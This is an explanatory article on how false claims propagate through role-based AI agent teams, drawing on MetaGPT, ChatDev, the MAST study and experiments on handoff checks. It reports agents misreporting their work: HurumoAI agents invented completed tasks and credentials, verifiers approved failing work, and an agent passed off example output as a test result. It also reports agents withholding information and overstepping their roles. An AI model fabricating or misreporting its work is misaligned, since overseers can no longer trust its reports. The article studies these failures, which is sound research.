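# Error cascades in role-based AI agent teams when no agent checks the facts

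## Role-based agent teams and factual fidelity

A role-based agent team is a set of AI programs that divide a job among themselves as a company's staff would. One program acts as product manager, another as engineer and another as tester, and each works largely from what the previous one wrote. The best-known early designs, published in 2023, were for writing software. Developers now also build similar teams for research, data analysis and customer service.

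In a role-based agent team, a false statement can get into an early document, and there may be no agent with both the job and the means to check it against the evidence. Later agents may then repeat the statement, build on it and approve it until it reaches the finished product. This is called an error cascade.

### Agents, roles and handoffs

The main component of such a team is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. In Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues' *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent is a language model plus the software around it (tools, a memory, ways of sending messages) that lets it carry out a task on its own. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the journalist Evan Ratliff explains that a chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent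 is given a goal, such as booking a flight, along with the dates and a credit card number, and then carries it out. The only information an agent receives while working is its context, which consists of its instructions, the messages sent to it and whatever its tools have fetched.

A role is a job assigned to an agent in its written instructions. *ChatDev*, a 2023 design, included a chief executive. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints the prompt for this role, which begins "You are Chief Executive Officer" and lists duties in decision-making, policy and strategy. Such a prompt may well change how the model writes and what it concentrates on, but it gives the model no information about the customer or the market. The developer has to supply that separately, through documents or a search tool.

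A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In *Orchestration and handoffs*, the AI company OpenAI uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation. It uses "agents as tools" when a manager agent calls on specialists but still writes the final reply itself. Both patterns contain handoffs in the wider sense, because one agent uses what another has written.

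Suppose a client wants a market report. A manager agent splits the request into tasks. A researcher agent searches the web and writes notes, an analyst agent turns the notes into findings, a writer agent turns the findings into a report, and a reviewer agent reads and approves the report. Only the researcher has opened the original articles. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the writer has only the analyst's findings to work from, and the reviewer has only the finished report.

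Reid and colleagues point out that departments tend to automate their work separately, so organisations end up with agents in different roles that have to deal with one another. For example, a personnel agent processing a new employee needs an IT agent to set up accounts and a finance agent to set up pay. The same report lists six ways such systems fail, including "cascading reliability failure", where the network passes on and reinforces the mistakes of single agents.

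### The simulated software company

Two designs from 2023 that later work keeps revisiting are both modeled on a software firm. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges five agents in a fixed order. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The Architect turns the requirements into a system design, with lists of files, data structures and interfaces. The Project Manager turns the design into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA Engineer writes tests for it.

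Hong and colleagues warn in their abstract of "cascading hallucinations" in systems that simply chain models together (a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported). They compare free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a whispered message gets garbled as it is passed along. To address this, they replaced chat with documents in set formats, which agents post to a shared pool, and each agent takes the information its role requires. A set format does prevent some losses, since an empty field is easy to notice, but an invented statistic about users can fit the format of a requirements document just as well as a real one.

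Early versions of MetaGPT also missed errors during review, which Hong and colleagues attributed to hallucination. They therefore had the Engineer run its code against tests and try again, up to three times, when a test failed. This raised the success rate by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points on two standard sets of programming problems. Running the code checks it against something other than the agents' own writing. MetaGPT has no such step for factual claims in the requirements. The Product Manager can search the web, but when the Engineer's code fails, the Engineer looks for the cause by comparing the code with the requirements and the design, which other agents wrote.

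*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used the original MetaGPT code as a point of comparison and found that each role worked on the previous role's output instead of the shared environment in which the task was set. As a result, files accumulated where the Architect's design had put them, not where the task required them. No agent had stated a falsehood about the world, but the agents had kept their work consistent with an upstream document instead of with the task itself.

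*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the conversation between agents that Hong and colleagues had removed. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and each of these phases into subtasks. In each subtask two agents, an instructor and an assistant, talk until they agree on a solution. The next phase receives the solution without the conversation behind it, because the models of the time could hold only a limited amount of text and Qian and colleagues wanted to keep unnecessary information from later agents.

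ChatDev also has a defence against error, called "communicative dehallucination". Before answering, the assistant asks the instructor for specifics, such as the exact name of a software library. This makes vague instructions more precise but doesn't test them, since the reply comes from the other agent in the same conversation. Qian and colleagues were concerned with "coding hallucinations", meaning code that is incomplete, fails to run or misses the requirements. They scored their software on whether it contained unfinished placeholders, whether it ran, and how close the code came to the original request. For closeness, they turned the code and the request into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured the distance between them. This is the nearest either paper comes to a comparison with source material, and it is a crude measure. ChatDev and its two rivals all scored between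 0.76 and 0.80 on it, while the share of their programs that ran varied from 36% to 88%. One wrong number in an otherwise relevant program would hardly change the score.

These papers support the claim that roles helped 2023 models produce working software, but neither study measured how many false statements the agents made. In a small trial on two tasks, MetaGPT's Engineer working alone scored 1 out of 4 for how well its code ran and needed 10 manual corrections. Adding the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager raised the score to 4 and reduced the corrections to 2.5.

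### How developers build the teams in 2026

Creating a role takes a few lines in a text file. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the file contains a name, a description, a list of permitted tools and a set of instructions. The main agent uses the descriptions to decide which "subagent" should get a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. One sample file defines a code reviewer that can search and read the project's files. Its instructions call for feedback on "quality, security, and best practices" but don't include looking up facts, although its tools would allow it.

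The published rosters resemble one another. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a coordinator, a developer, a researcher who searches the web and a reviewer who checks code quality. Daniel Vaughan's *gstack* (2026) describes a toolkit by the investor Garry Tan that gives Claude Code a chief executive, an engineering manager, a designer, a reviewer, a quality-assurance lead, a security officer and a release engineer. Anthropic also uses roles internally. In its *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), one agent may own a project's data analysis while another enforces the design standard and a third runs the research synthesis. It also recommends having a separate agent verify the work. Vendors and enthusiasts chose to publish these examples, so the examples are better evidence of how people design teams than of how the average company runs one.

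The starter example for CrewAI, an open-source framework for building agent teams, has two agents. A "Senior Data Researcher" has a web search tool and must deliver ten bullet points on a topic. A "Reporting Analyst" receives them and is told to "expand each topic into a full section for a report". The file lists no tools for the analyst, so anything it adds to the bullet points must come from the model's general training or from invention. Developers could fix this by adding one line to the file, but the example is meant to be copied, so they may copy the problem too.

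CrewAI also offers a version in which tasks have no fixed owners. Instead, a manager agent plans the work, assigns it according to what each agent can do, and validates the results. Whether that validation catches a false claim depends on what information the manager can access.

Claude Code has an experimental feature for larger teams, which is off by default. One session leads, dividing the work and combining the results, while its "teammates" work in separate contexts. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates load the project's general instructions and tools but not the lead's conversation history, so a correction the user gave the lead reaches a teammate only if the lead passes it on. Teammates can also draft a plan and send it to the lead for approval before they start, but the software approves it on arrival without the lead reviewing it. For a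 stricter check, developers can attach a script that runs when an agent tries to mark a task as complete and can block completion, based on whatever test the developer chooses. Such a script would be a gate, meaning a check at a handoff that can stop or correct the output before the next agent sees it.

OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can. Anthropic considers a single session more effective than a team for sequential work, which is the kind of work role-based agents do when each passes its output to the next.

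### What counts as a factual error

A piece of work has factual fidelity when its claims agree with the documents, data or approved text it is supposed to reflect.

A factuality error is a claim that contradicts the facts, or the reference answer in a test. For example, an agent with no documents to work from might date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991. A faithfulness error is a claim that the evidence given to the agent contradicts or does not support, such as a summary that gives a company's sales growth as 14% when its annual report says 4%.

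The growth figure is presumably false as well as unfaithful, and the two often coincide, but not always. If the annual report contains a misprint, an agent that copies it is faithful but wrong. An agent can also be unfaithful while saying something correct, for example by adding a true sentence about the company that appears nowhere in the report. That addition might be welcome in a general briefing, but it is a mistake in the redesign of a website whose wording the client has already approved. The distinction also matters when interpreting experimental results, because a good result on a test of factuality, which marks answers against a key, does not guarantee a good result on a test of faithfulness, which compares a summary with its document.

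Factual errors are a separate problem from poor style, and a report can have either without the other. They also differ from code that does not run, because that failure is obvious. A pricing page that shows last year's price will still pass any test that checks only whether the page loads.

### HurumoAI

In June 2025 Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents to see what would happen. He told the story on his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the staff: Kyle was co-chief executive alongside Ratliff, Ash was chief technology and product officer, Megan ran sales and marketing, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate. They had email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts. Their main job was to create an app. Ratliff says they produced useful work and,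 under a tightly structured routine, built a working prototype within three months.

The agents also made things up. Ratliff told Scientific American that they would phone him unprompted to describe work they had done that day, when they had done none of it. Ash once delivered a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, though no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment, neither of which existed. Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made-up".

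The inventions lasted because the agents had memories. UX Magazine's *The Confabulation Machine* describes each agent's memory as expanding and usually unreliable. According to Rock-Torcivia, once an agent had fabricated something, the fabrication stayed in memory as a permanent fact, and the agent later recalled it as true. This kind of memory works as a handoff from an agent to its later self, which receives the claim with no sign that it was baseless.

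All of this is one person's account of one company. The 10% is an estimate Ratliff gave in conversation, not a count, and he was making a show about how strange the experience was. The number is therefore not a reliable error rate for agent teams in general. The case is more useful as an example of how errors can happen in such a team.

Ash's 40% was an error. It would become a cascade only if a later agent relied on it, for example if Megan put "40% faster" into a sales pitch, and nobody had compared the figure with the development records in between. The published accounts do not follow the figure any further, but they do describe a small cascade from start to finish. Ratliff once made a joke about a company offsite, and the agents took it for a plan. They exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, each building on the ones before, until they had used up $30 of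 paid computing credit and Ratliff shut them down. Asking Ratliff whether he meant it would have settled the matter, and Rock-Torcivia mentions no agent that did.

None of the five job titles on Ratliff's staff at HurumoAI included checking work against evidence, and in the end he did it himself. He found that being the only human executive made more work for him, because he constantly had to verify whether what the agents handed him was real.

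## Why no role answers for the facts

As is typical, none of HurumoAI's job titles covers checking claims. Roles divide up the work of making something, and a job is easy to forget when nothing visibly breaks without it.

In a simple example, a company that sells booking software to clinics assigns a new product page to a manager agent, a designer agent and an engineer agent. The company's approved fact sheet lists 1,200 clinics as users of the software. The manager reads the fact sheet but writes 12,000 in its brief for the other two agents.

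| Agent | What it must deliver | What it has in its context | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A brief, then approval of the finished page | The fact sheet and, later, the brief and the page | The page covers everything in the brief |
| Designer | A layout with the text in place | The brief | The page is clear and follows the house style |
| Engineer | A working page | The design and its text | The page loads, the links work and it matches the design |

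The designer puts 12,000 in large type at the top because it is the most impressive number in the brief. The engineer builds the page and runs tests, which confirm that it loads and matches the design. The manager then checks the page against the brief line by line and finds that everything is there, including the 12,000 clinics. All three have followed their instructions, but the number of clinics is wrong by a factor of ten.

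The designer and the engineer could not have compared the number with the fact sheet, because neither had the fact sheet. The manager had it, but its instructions were to compare the page with the brief, which the manager had written. To catch the error, an agent would need both the fact sheet and the job of comparing the number with it.

Giving every document to every agent would defeat much of the purpose of dividing the work, so agents usually rely on messages such as the brief. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes this arrangement as a "coordination tax", in which agents have to compress what the team knows into the messages they send one another.

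### What real role instructions ask for

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reprints ChatDev's original prompts, which leave the same gap. The Programmer must write software that meets the customer's request, the Code Reviewer must fix bugs and make the code better and more robust, and the Software Test Engineer must test how the program functions. Each prompt includes the customer's task, but none asks the agent to compare a statement in the product with a document. However, people mostly used ChatDev to make software such as games and calculators, which rarely comes with a fact sheet.

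Newer prompts can also lack any instruction to check facts. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested a team with a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer on mathematics and science problems. They told the Reviewer to approve only complete answers in the right form, and a count of 12,000 clinics would have the right form even if it were wrong.

A prompt can assign responsibility for the facts in a few words. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a paper about saving computer memory, includes a manager prompt that assigns "web evidence and source-grounded facts" to a researcher agent. According to the prompt, the software will also send the proposed answer to an independent verifier. The manager still depends on others for the facts because it receives the researcher's report without the working history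 behind it.

An agent can ignore a duty that exists only in its prompt, though. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. In the enforced version, a Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything, an Executor edits the files but sees only a brief, and a Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence before giving a verdict. The two kinds of team passed about equally often, but Verifiers tried to edit the code instead of judging it 256 times with prompt-only roles and 72 times with enforced roles.

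TeamBench also gives a rough idea of how much an agent misses when it has to work from another agent's account of the requirements. On average, only 21% of the critical details in the Planner's messages appeared in the Executor's tool inputs or outputs. This is a lower bound on the share of details the Executor used, since it can act on a detail without repeating its wording. The Verifiers had the full requirements and the job of checking the work against them, but they still approved 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict.

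### Expert titles and accuracy

Developers might hope that an agent's job title partly makes up for this. An agent cast as a senior financial analyst might recall financial facts better or take more care with them. Several experiments have tested whether such roles improve recall, mostly by asking a model the same questions with and without an expert persona (an instruction to act as a specialist).

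The largest recent study is by Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*. It tested 100 profiles of scientific and engineering professions from a public collection of 503. Each profile is a manual, typically about 2,500 words long, on the field's methods, tools and common mistakes. The model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered questions from nine science tests under five conditions: the matching profile, only that profile's opening sentence (for example, "You are an experienced bioinformatician"), a general guide to scientific rigour, the profile of an unrelated profession, and the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

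On the 4,488 questions with valid answers under all five conditions, the matching profile scored an average of 0.6 percentage points lower than the plain instruction. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so the profile probably made little difference and may have slightly lowered scores. The profile of the wrong profession did about as well as the matching one, scoring 0.3 points higher. Successful calls with the matching profile cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as those with the plain instruction. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that publishes the profiles, and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

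Kassis also gave the model tools and 60 hard problems in bioinformatics. The model solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. Much of that gap came from runs that hit a limit on time or text, because the software resent the long profile at every turn. In the first round of runs, attempts that finished within the limits succeeded about 88% of the time with or without the profile.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. They tried 12 personas on six models, including small open ones such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona may push the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

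The same expert personas raised scores on a test of open-ended answers, which a language model marks out of ten. Scores rose for writing, role play, reasoning, science and extracting information from a text. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better format, tone and attention to what the user wanted. They say that the science persona, for example, added no knowledge but led the model to structure its answers in a way that the judging model scored higher. A role title can therefore make work look more expert without making it more accurate, which is a problem if the next agent judges the work by how it reads.

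Results from other studies are more mixed. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) used prompts such as "You are an expert in the field of philosophy" on a corrected version of MMLU. On one subject, the effect ranged from a 3% gain to a 9% loss depending on the model. Kassis cites a 2025 study by Basil and colleagues, which tested six models on difficult science and general knowledge questions and found no consistent benefit from expert personas.

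Yang and colleagues found a similar result for a whole team. They deleted every role instruction and told all three agents only that they were solving the problem together. The agents mostly stopped keeping to separate jobs, but the accuracy of the first answer the team submitted did not fall.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns factuality, because the questions have answer keys and the models mostly answered from memory. We can infer little from it about faithfulness, such as whether a "senior analyst" copies a number out of an annual report more carefully than an untitled agent does. The improvement in extraction that Hu and colleagues found hints that a persona could help there, but the judge scored the whole answer rather than counting errors. In any case, a title can't supply facts the designer doesn't have, such as how many clinics use the software.

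### The MAST study

The most cited evidence on how agent teams fail comes from Cemri and colleagues, who produced a classification called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The October 2025 version of their study covers 1,642 traces (complete records of what the agents in a run wrote and did) from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT.

Cemri and colleagues identified types of failure by reading traces, without starting from a list of expected failures. Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. Three experts then labelled small batches of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model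 labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

The result was 14 "failure modes" in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is over (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
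| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), premature termination (6.2%) |

These percentages are shares of all the failures found, not of all the runs. Disobeying the role accounts for only 1.5% of failures. That is one of the smallest shares, but it matters most for role-based teams because it shows that far more went wrong while agents kept to their roles.

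Of MAST's failure modes, the three about verification come closest to covering false claims. Premature termination means the agents stop before they have exchanged the necessary information or met the goal. No or incomplete verification means they skip some or all checks of the results. Incorrect verification means they check the results but fail to validate crucial information properly.

ChatDev's chess program is an example of incomplete verification. It passed the checks in ChatDev's review phases because it compiled, but it had runtime bugs, and no agent had validated it against the rules of chess. Those rules are easy to find, and most language models can recite them. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifying agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked them to be thorough.

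Two of the smaller cases more closely resemble the case of the 12,000 clinics. In one, a pair of agents had to work out what a shopper spent on an aquarium, some supplies and 20 fish, but the problem gave no price for the fish. One agent wrote code that entered $20 as the cost of the fish, confusing it with the number of fish. The code ran without errors and printed 43, and the agent reported a total of $43. In the other, an agent in a team fixing a software bug wrote that its output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the test had passed.

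A run can also succeed without proper checking. The o1 model found missing or incorrect verification in some successful runs of both ChatDev and MetaGPT. For example, it labelled 20% of ChatDev's successful runs as having incorrect verification. A developer who checks only whether a run completed its task would not notice this.

### What happened when the researchers changed the roles

Cemri and colleagues then tested repairs to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, without changing the underlying model. In the original system, a subordinate agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the requirements. The first repair rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases specific to the task. This raised the share of tasks completed from 25.0% to 34.4%.

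ChatDev normally runs through its phases once. The second repair made it repeat them until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. Cemri and colleagues describe this as adding a check against the task's high-level goal. Completion rose to 40.6%, 15.6 points above the original.

On 32 tasks, those percentages mean 8, 11 and 13 working programs. Three or five extra programs is encouraging but could be partly luck, and on a larger set of standard programming problems the same repairs raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%. Cemri and colleagues say the improvements are not substantial. The new prompts also still give no agent the job of comparing claims with a document.

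In a separate trial on mathematics problems, the researchers did assign a similar job. They added a Verifier and told it in its prompt that values the other agents had assumed were not valid, and that it must rely on the values stated in the problem. The agents with the fish needed this same rule. With GPT-4, the new three-agent team scored 85.5% against 84.75% for the original pair, which is no real difference. With GPT-4o, it scored 88.8% against 84.25%. However, giving the original pair a clearer prompt with a section for verification did at least as well with both models, so the gain cannot be credited to the extra role.

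MAST has other limits as evidence about factual errors. About three quarters of its traces (1,249 of 1,642) come from coding or mathematics. The models are several generations old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strongest. The study counts a run as a failure when the team does not achieve its task, so a product page with the wrong number of clinics would probably pass as a completed task. MAST therefore gives no rate for false claims in finished work.

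MAST also leaves out some kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues built MAST from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that belong to different people and hold private information can fail in ways that MAST does not include. Teams that span several departments or companies may be more like this second group.

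Cemri and colleagues measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for the seven systems in the study, using different benchmarks for different systems. Some later papers have applied these findings too broadly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), for example, gives this range as the failure rate of agent teams "in production".

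### A forecast with nothing behind it

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment included a team in which no stage tested the evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, and organised the model's work in five ways. One was a strict pipeline, in which a researcher passed its findings to an analyst, who passed an analysis to a forecaster. The others were an average of independent forecasts, a debate, a planner with specialists, and a group that talked until it agreed. Every agent had the same access to betting prices, and none could search the web.

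One question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would beat the 7.5-point spread, which meant winning by at least eight points. The agents had no useful information about the game, and the market probability was about 50%. Four of the five arrangements answered 50%, but the pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills beat the spread.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov blame the team's structure. The first two stages gave the forecaster an analysis to act on, so it committed to a number, even though the analysis was, in their words, "a polite gloss on no real evidence". The forecaster's job was to turn an analysis into a probability, and no stage was responsible for checking whether the analysis was based on evidence.

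This question was one of 100, chosen because the five answers differed so much. A wrong forecast also isn't a false statement, and something with a 25% chance happens fairly often. Over all the questions, the pipeline had the best average score of the five, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. On a question about the price of oil, it gave 85% when the rest gave between 12% and 58%, and it was on the right side. The pipeline's confident forecasts were therefore sometimes right, and the only objection is that its forecasts were just as confident when the first stage had found nothing.

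### Better organisation or better models

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that improving the models will not be enough to remove the failures in MAST. They support this with an analogy to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically even when their members are capable. They also point out that ChatDev completed more tasks after they reorganised it without changing the model.

The percentages in MAST show how often each kind of failure occurred, but it would take a different experiment to find out what would have prevented the failures. People still use the percentages to rule out the model as a cause. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, for instance, write that 79% of the failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". (In the October 2025 version of MAST, the two categories add up to 76.5%.) But the "system design" category includes repeating steps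 and disobeying the task, and a better model might not do those things. Cemri and colleagues accept that weaknesses in the model are one possible cause of disobeyed instructions.

Their appendix contains a small version of that experiment. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks each, once with a weak model, CodeLlama-7b, and once with a stronger one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Total failures across all 14 modes fell from 801 to 293 in ChatDev and from 580 to 213 in MetaGPT. The stronger model cut failures by 63% in both systems with no change to the organisation, which seems to be a larger effect than either of the repairs to ChatDev had.

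But the stronger model did not help equally with everything. In ChatDev, cases of missing or incomplete verification fell from 67 to 16. In MetaGPT they fell only from 55 to 51, although cases of incorrect verification fell from 56 to 32. Cemri and colleagues note elsewhere that ChatDev puts more weight on checking, with separate phases for review and testing. A stronger model probably improves checking when the team already includes that step, but does less to add the step when it is missing. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from two models and two systems, and another model did the labelling.

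In the 2026 experiment by Yang and colleagues, an evaluator with the correct answer would tell the team whether it was right and give it a hint if not, but the team could consult the evaluator only when the Reviewer approved an answer. The Reviewer often withheld approval. When the researchers kept the same model (gemma-4) and role prompts but made the team submit an answer in every round, the team later corrected 61.3% of its wrong first answers, up from 19.8%. Some of the gain must come from having more attempts, and few workplaces have an evaluator that knows the answer, but the experiment shows how much can depend on who is allowed to consult a reliable source.

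In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would share information when they were told to cooperate and lost nothing by sharing. Several capable models still withheld it. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task itself, while small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that more intelligence alone will not solve coordination.

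On the other side, Kim and colleagues found that teams helped most where a single agent did badly and tended to hurt where it already did well, which suggests that elaborate organisation becomes less valuable as models improve. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared 11 models working alone and together, and found that their losses from collaborating followed the order of their capability without exception. But it also found that some failures, such as agents not asking each other questions or not combining what they knew, could be fixed with simple changes to the prompts rather than a better model.

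The argument for organisation seems stronger for factual errors than for failures in general. Better models probably make fewer mistakes when they read a fact sheet, and they may be quicker to query a number that looks odd. A stronger manager agent would therefore be less likely to write 12,000. But if it did, a stronger designer agent would still have only the brief to work from, and 12,000 is a believable number of clinics.

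## How a false figure gets harder to catch at each handoff

The figure of 12,000 clinics was the same in the brief, the design and the finished page, so anyone with the fact sheet could have found the mistake at any stage. In reports and analyses, agents often do more than copy a number. An analyst may divide it by another number, and a writer may base an explanation on the result. The original figure might then be missing from the text.

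### One wrong number in four stages

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with a report on the aircraft maker Boeing. A researcher agent writes that the company's cost of goods sold (what it spent making its products) was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A writer agent reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and links the rise to supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

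Checking takes more work at each stage. A checker reading the researcher's notes has to look up one number. If it reads the analyst's output instead, it also has to look up the previous year's costs and redo the calculation. If it reads the writer's text, it has to find out whether supply chain problems raised Boeing's costs, and that claim may have no source.

The illustration doesn't give the previous year's costs, but a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies they were about $65.7 billion. From that starting point, the true $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%, and the writer would be explaining a rise that never happened. Correcting only the dollar figure in the final report would leave the percentage and the explanation wrong.

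### How detection fell

Singh and Pawar tested this with a team of four agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The Researcher extracted figures from company filings, the Analyst calculated changes and ratios from the Researcher's notes alone, the Writer produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checked only whether the report contradicted itself. The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers from experts. They used 140 of these, leaving out 10 that gave them no numbers to alter.

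After the Researcher had finished, and before the Analyst started, a program changed two or three numbers in each set of notes, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The false Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it is presumably an illustration and not one of the 346.)

Two detectors then checked each agent's output for the planted errors. One was GPT-4o, which was told to act as a financial auditor but had no access to the source. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's original notes.

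| Output examined | Caught by GPT-4o without the source | Caught by the program with reference answers | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 11.6 percentage points when the Analyst turned the notes into calculations, by another 7.2 when the Writer turned those into prose, and by only 2.3 at the Reviewer stage. Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text.

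Singh and Pawar conclude that the errors became disguised, but some may have dropped out of the text, where a detector could no longer flag them. In a later experiment with a different model and no checking, they found that 96.8% of the planted figures were still in the text after the Researcher, 92.2% after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% after the Reviewer. If the team in the earlier experiment also dropped figures at this rate, some of the 82 undetected errors were not in the final report.

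That explanation works less well for the Analyst's stage, where detection fell most but nearly all the figures were still present. Counting figures can also understate the remaining error. If the Writer leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3%, a program that searches for the planted number will find nothing, although the report is still wrong.

### Better models without the source

Singh and Pawar also tested four other models as the auditor at the first stage, where the errors were still raw numbers. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%.

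Depending on the model, detection ranged from 71% to 98% for false percentages but only from 49% to 86% for false dollar amounts. A profit margin that is 12 points too high can look absurd, whereas $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. Without the source, a model can only judge whether a figure is plausible, and Singh and Pawar argue that this limits what any model can catch.

They estimate that even Qwen would catch only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report. They projected this from the decline they had measured, and did not run Qwen on the later stages. They also don't report how often each model flagged correct figures, and a model that flagged every figure would do well on this test. Newer models will probably score higher, partly because they may have memorized the published accounts of large companies. But memorization won't help with unpublished figures, such as a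 client's internal sales.

### The gate test

In the third experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of a four-agent team on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks. Another used a number-matching program to check the report after the Reviewer finished. The last used the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a false figure, it marked the figure as wrong and added an instruction for the next agent to use a corrected one.

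| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

With the gates, 96 of the 140 reports ended up free of planted errors, compared with 26 when there were no checks. The gates flagged 266 figures, and only one was a false alarm.

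Removing a wrong figure was easier than replacing it. In 87 of the 266 cases, the false value disappeared but the next agent did not add the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute this to agents not following the gate's note, and suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. The correction rate was 54.0% with the gates and 26.6% without checks, so the gates added about 27 points.

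Singh and Pawar report that the gates lowered quality by 0.51 points, from 4.44 to 3.93, and attribute most of the loss to these gaps. The rater scored only internal consistency and could not see the true figures, so a smooth report about a false $71.2 billion could outscore an accurate report with a number missing. The size of the loss is also doubtful. The 4.44 comes from reports with a check at the end, which scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check even though the check changed nothing in the text. The gated reports scored 0.23 lower than reports with no check, a smaller difference than the 0.28 between two versions that should have been equally good.

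### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar use the gate results to predict how many errors will survive in a team of any length. They give each handoff an escape probability, which is the share of errors that the gate there does not catch. The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%, so the escape probabilities are 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. Multiplying them gives the predicted survival rate:

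0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers the gates missed because the agents had rounded them or written them differently, for example "71.2B" instead of "$71.2 billion".

But the multiplication itself is a bigger problem. All the gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice what the formula predicts. (Fewer than that survived to the final report, because agents dropped some of the false figures without any prompting.)

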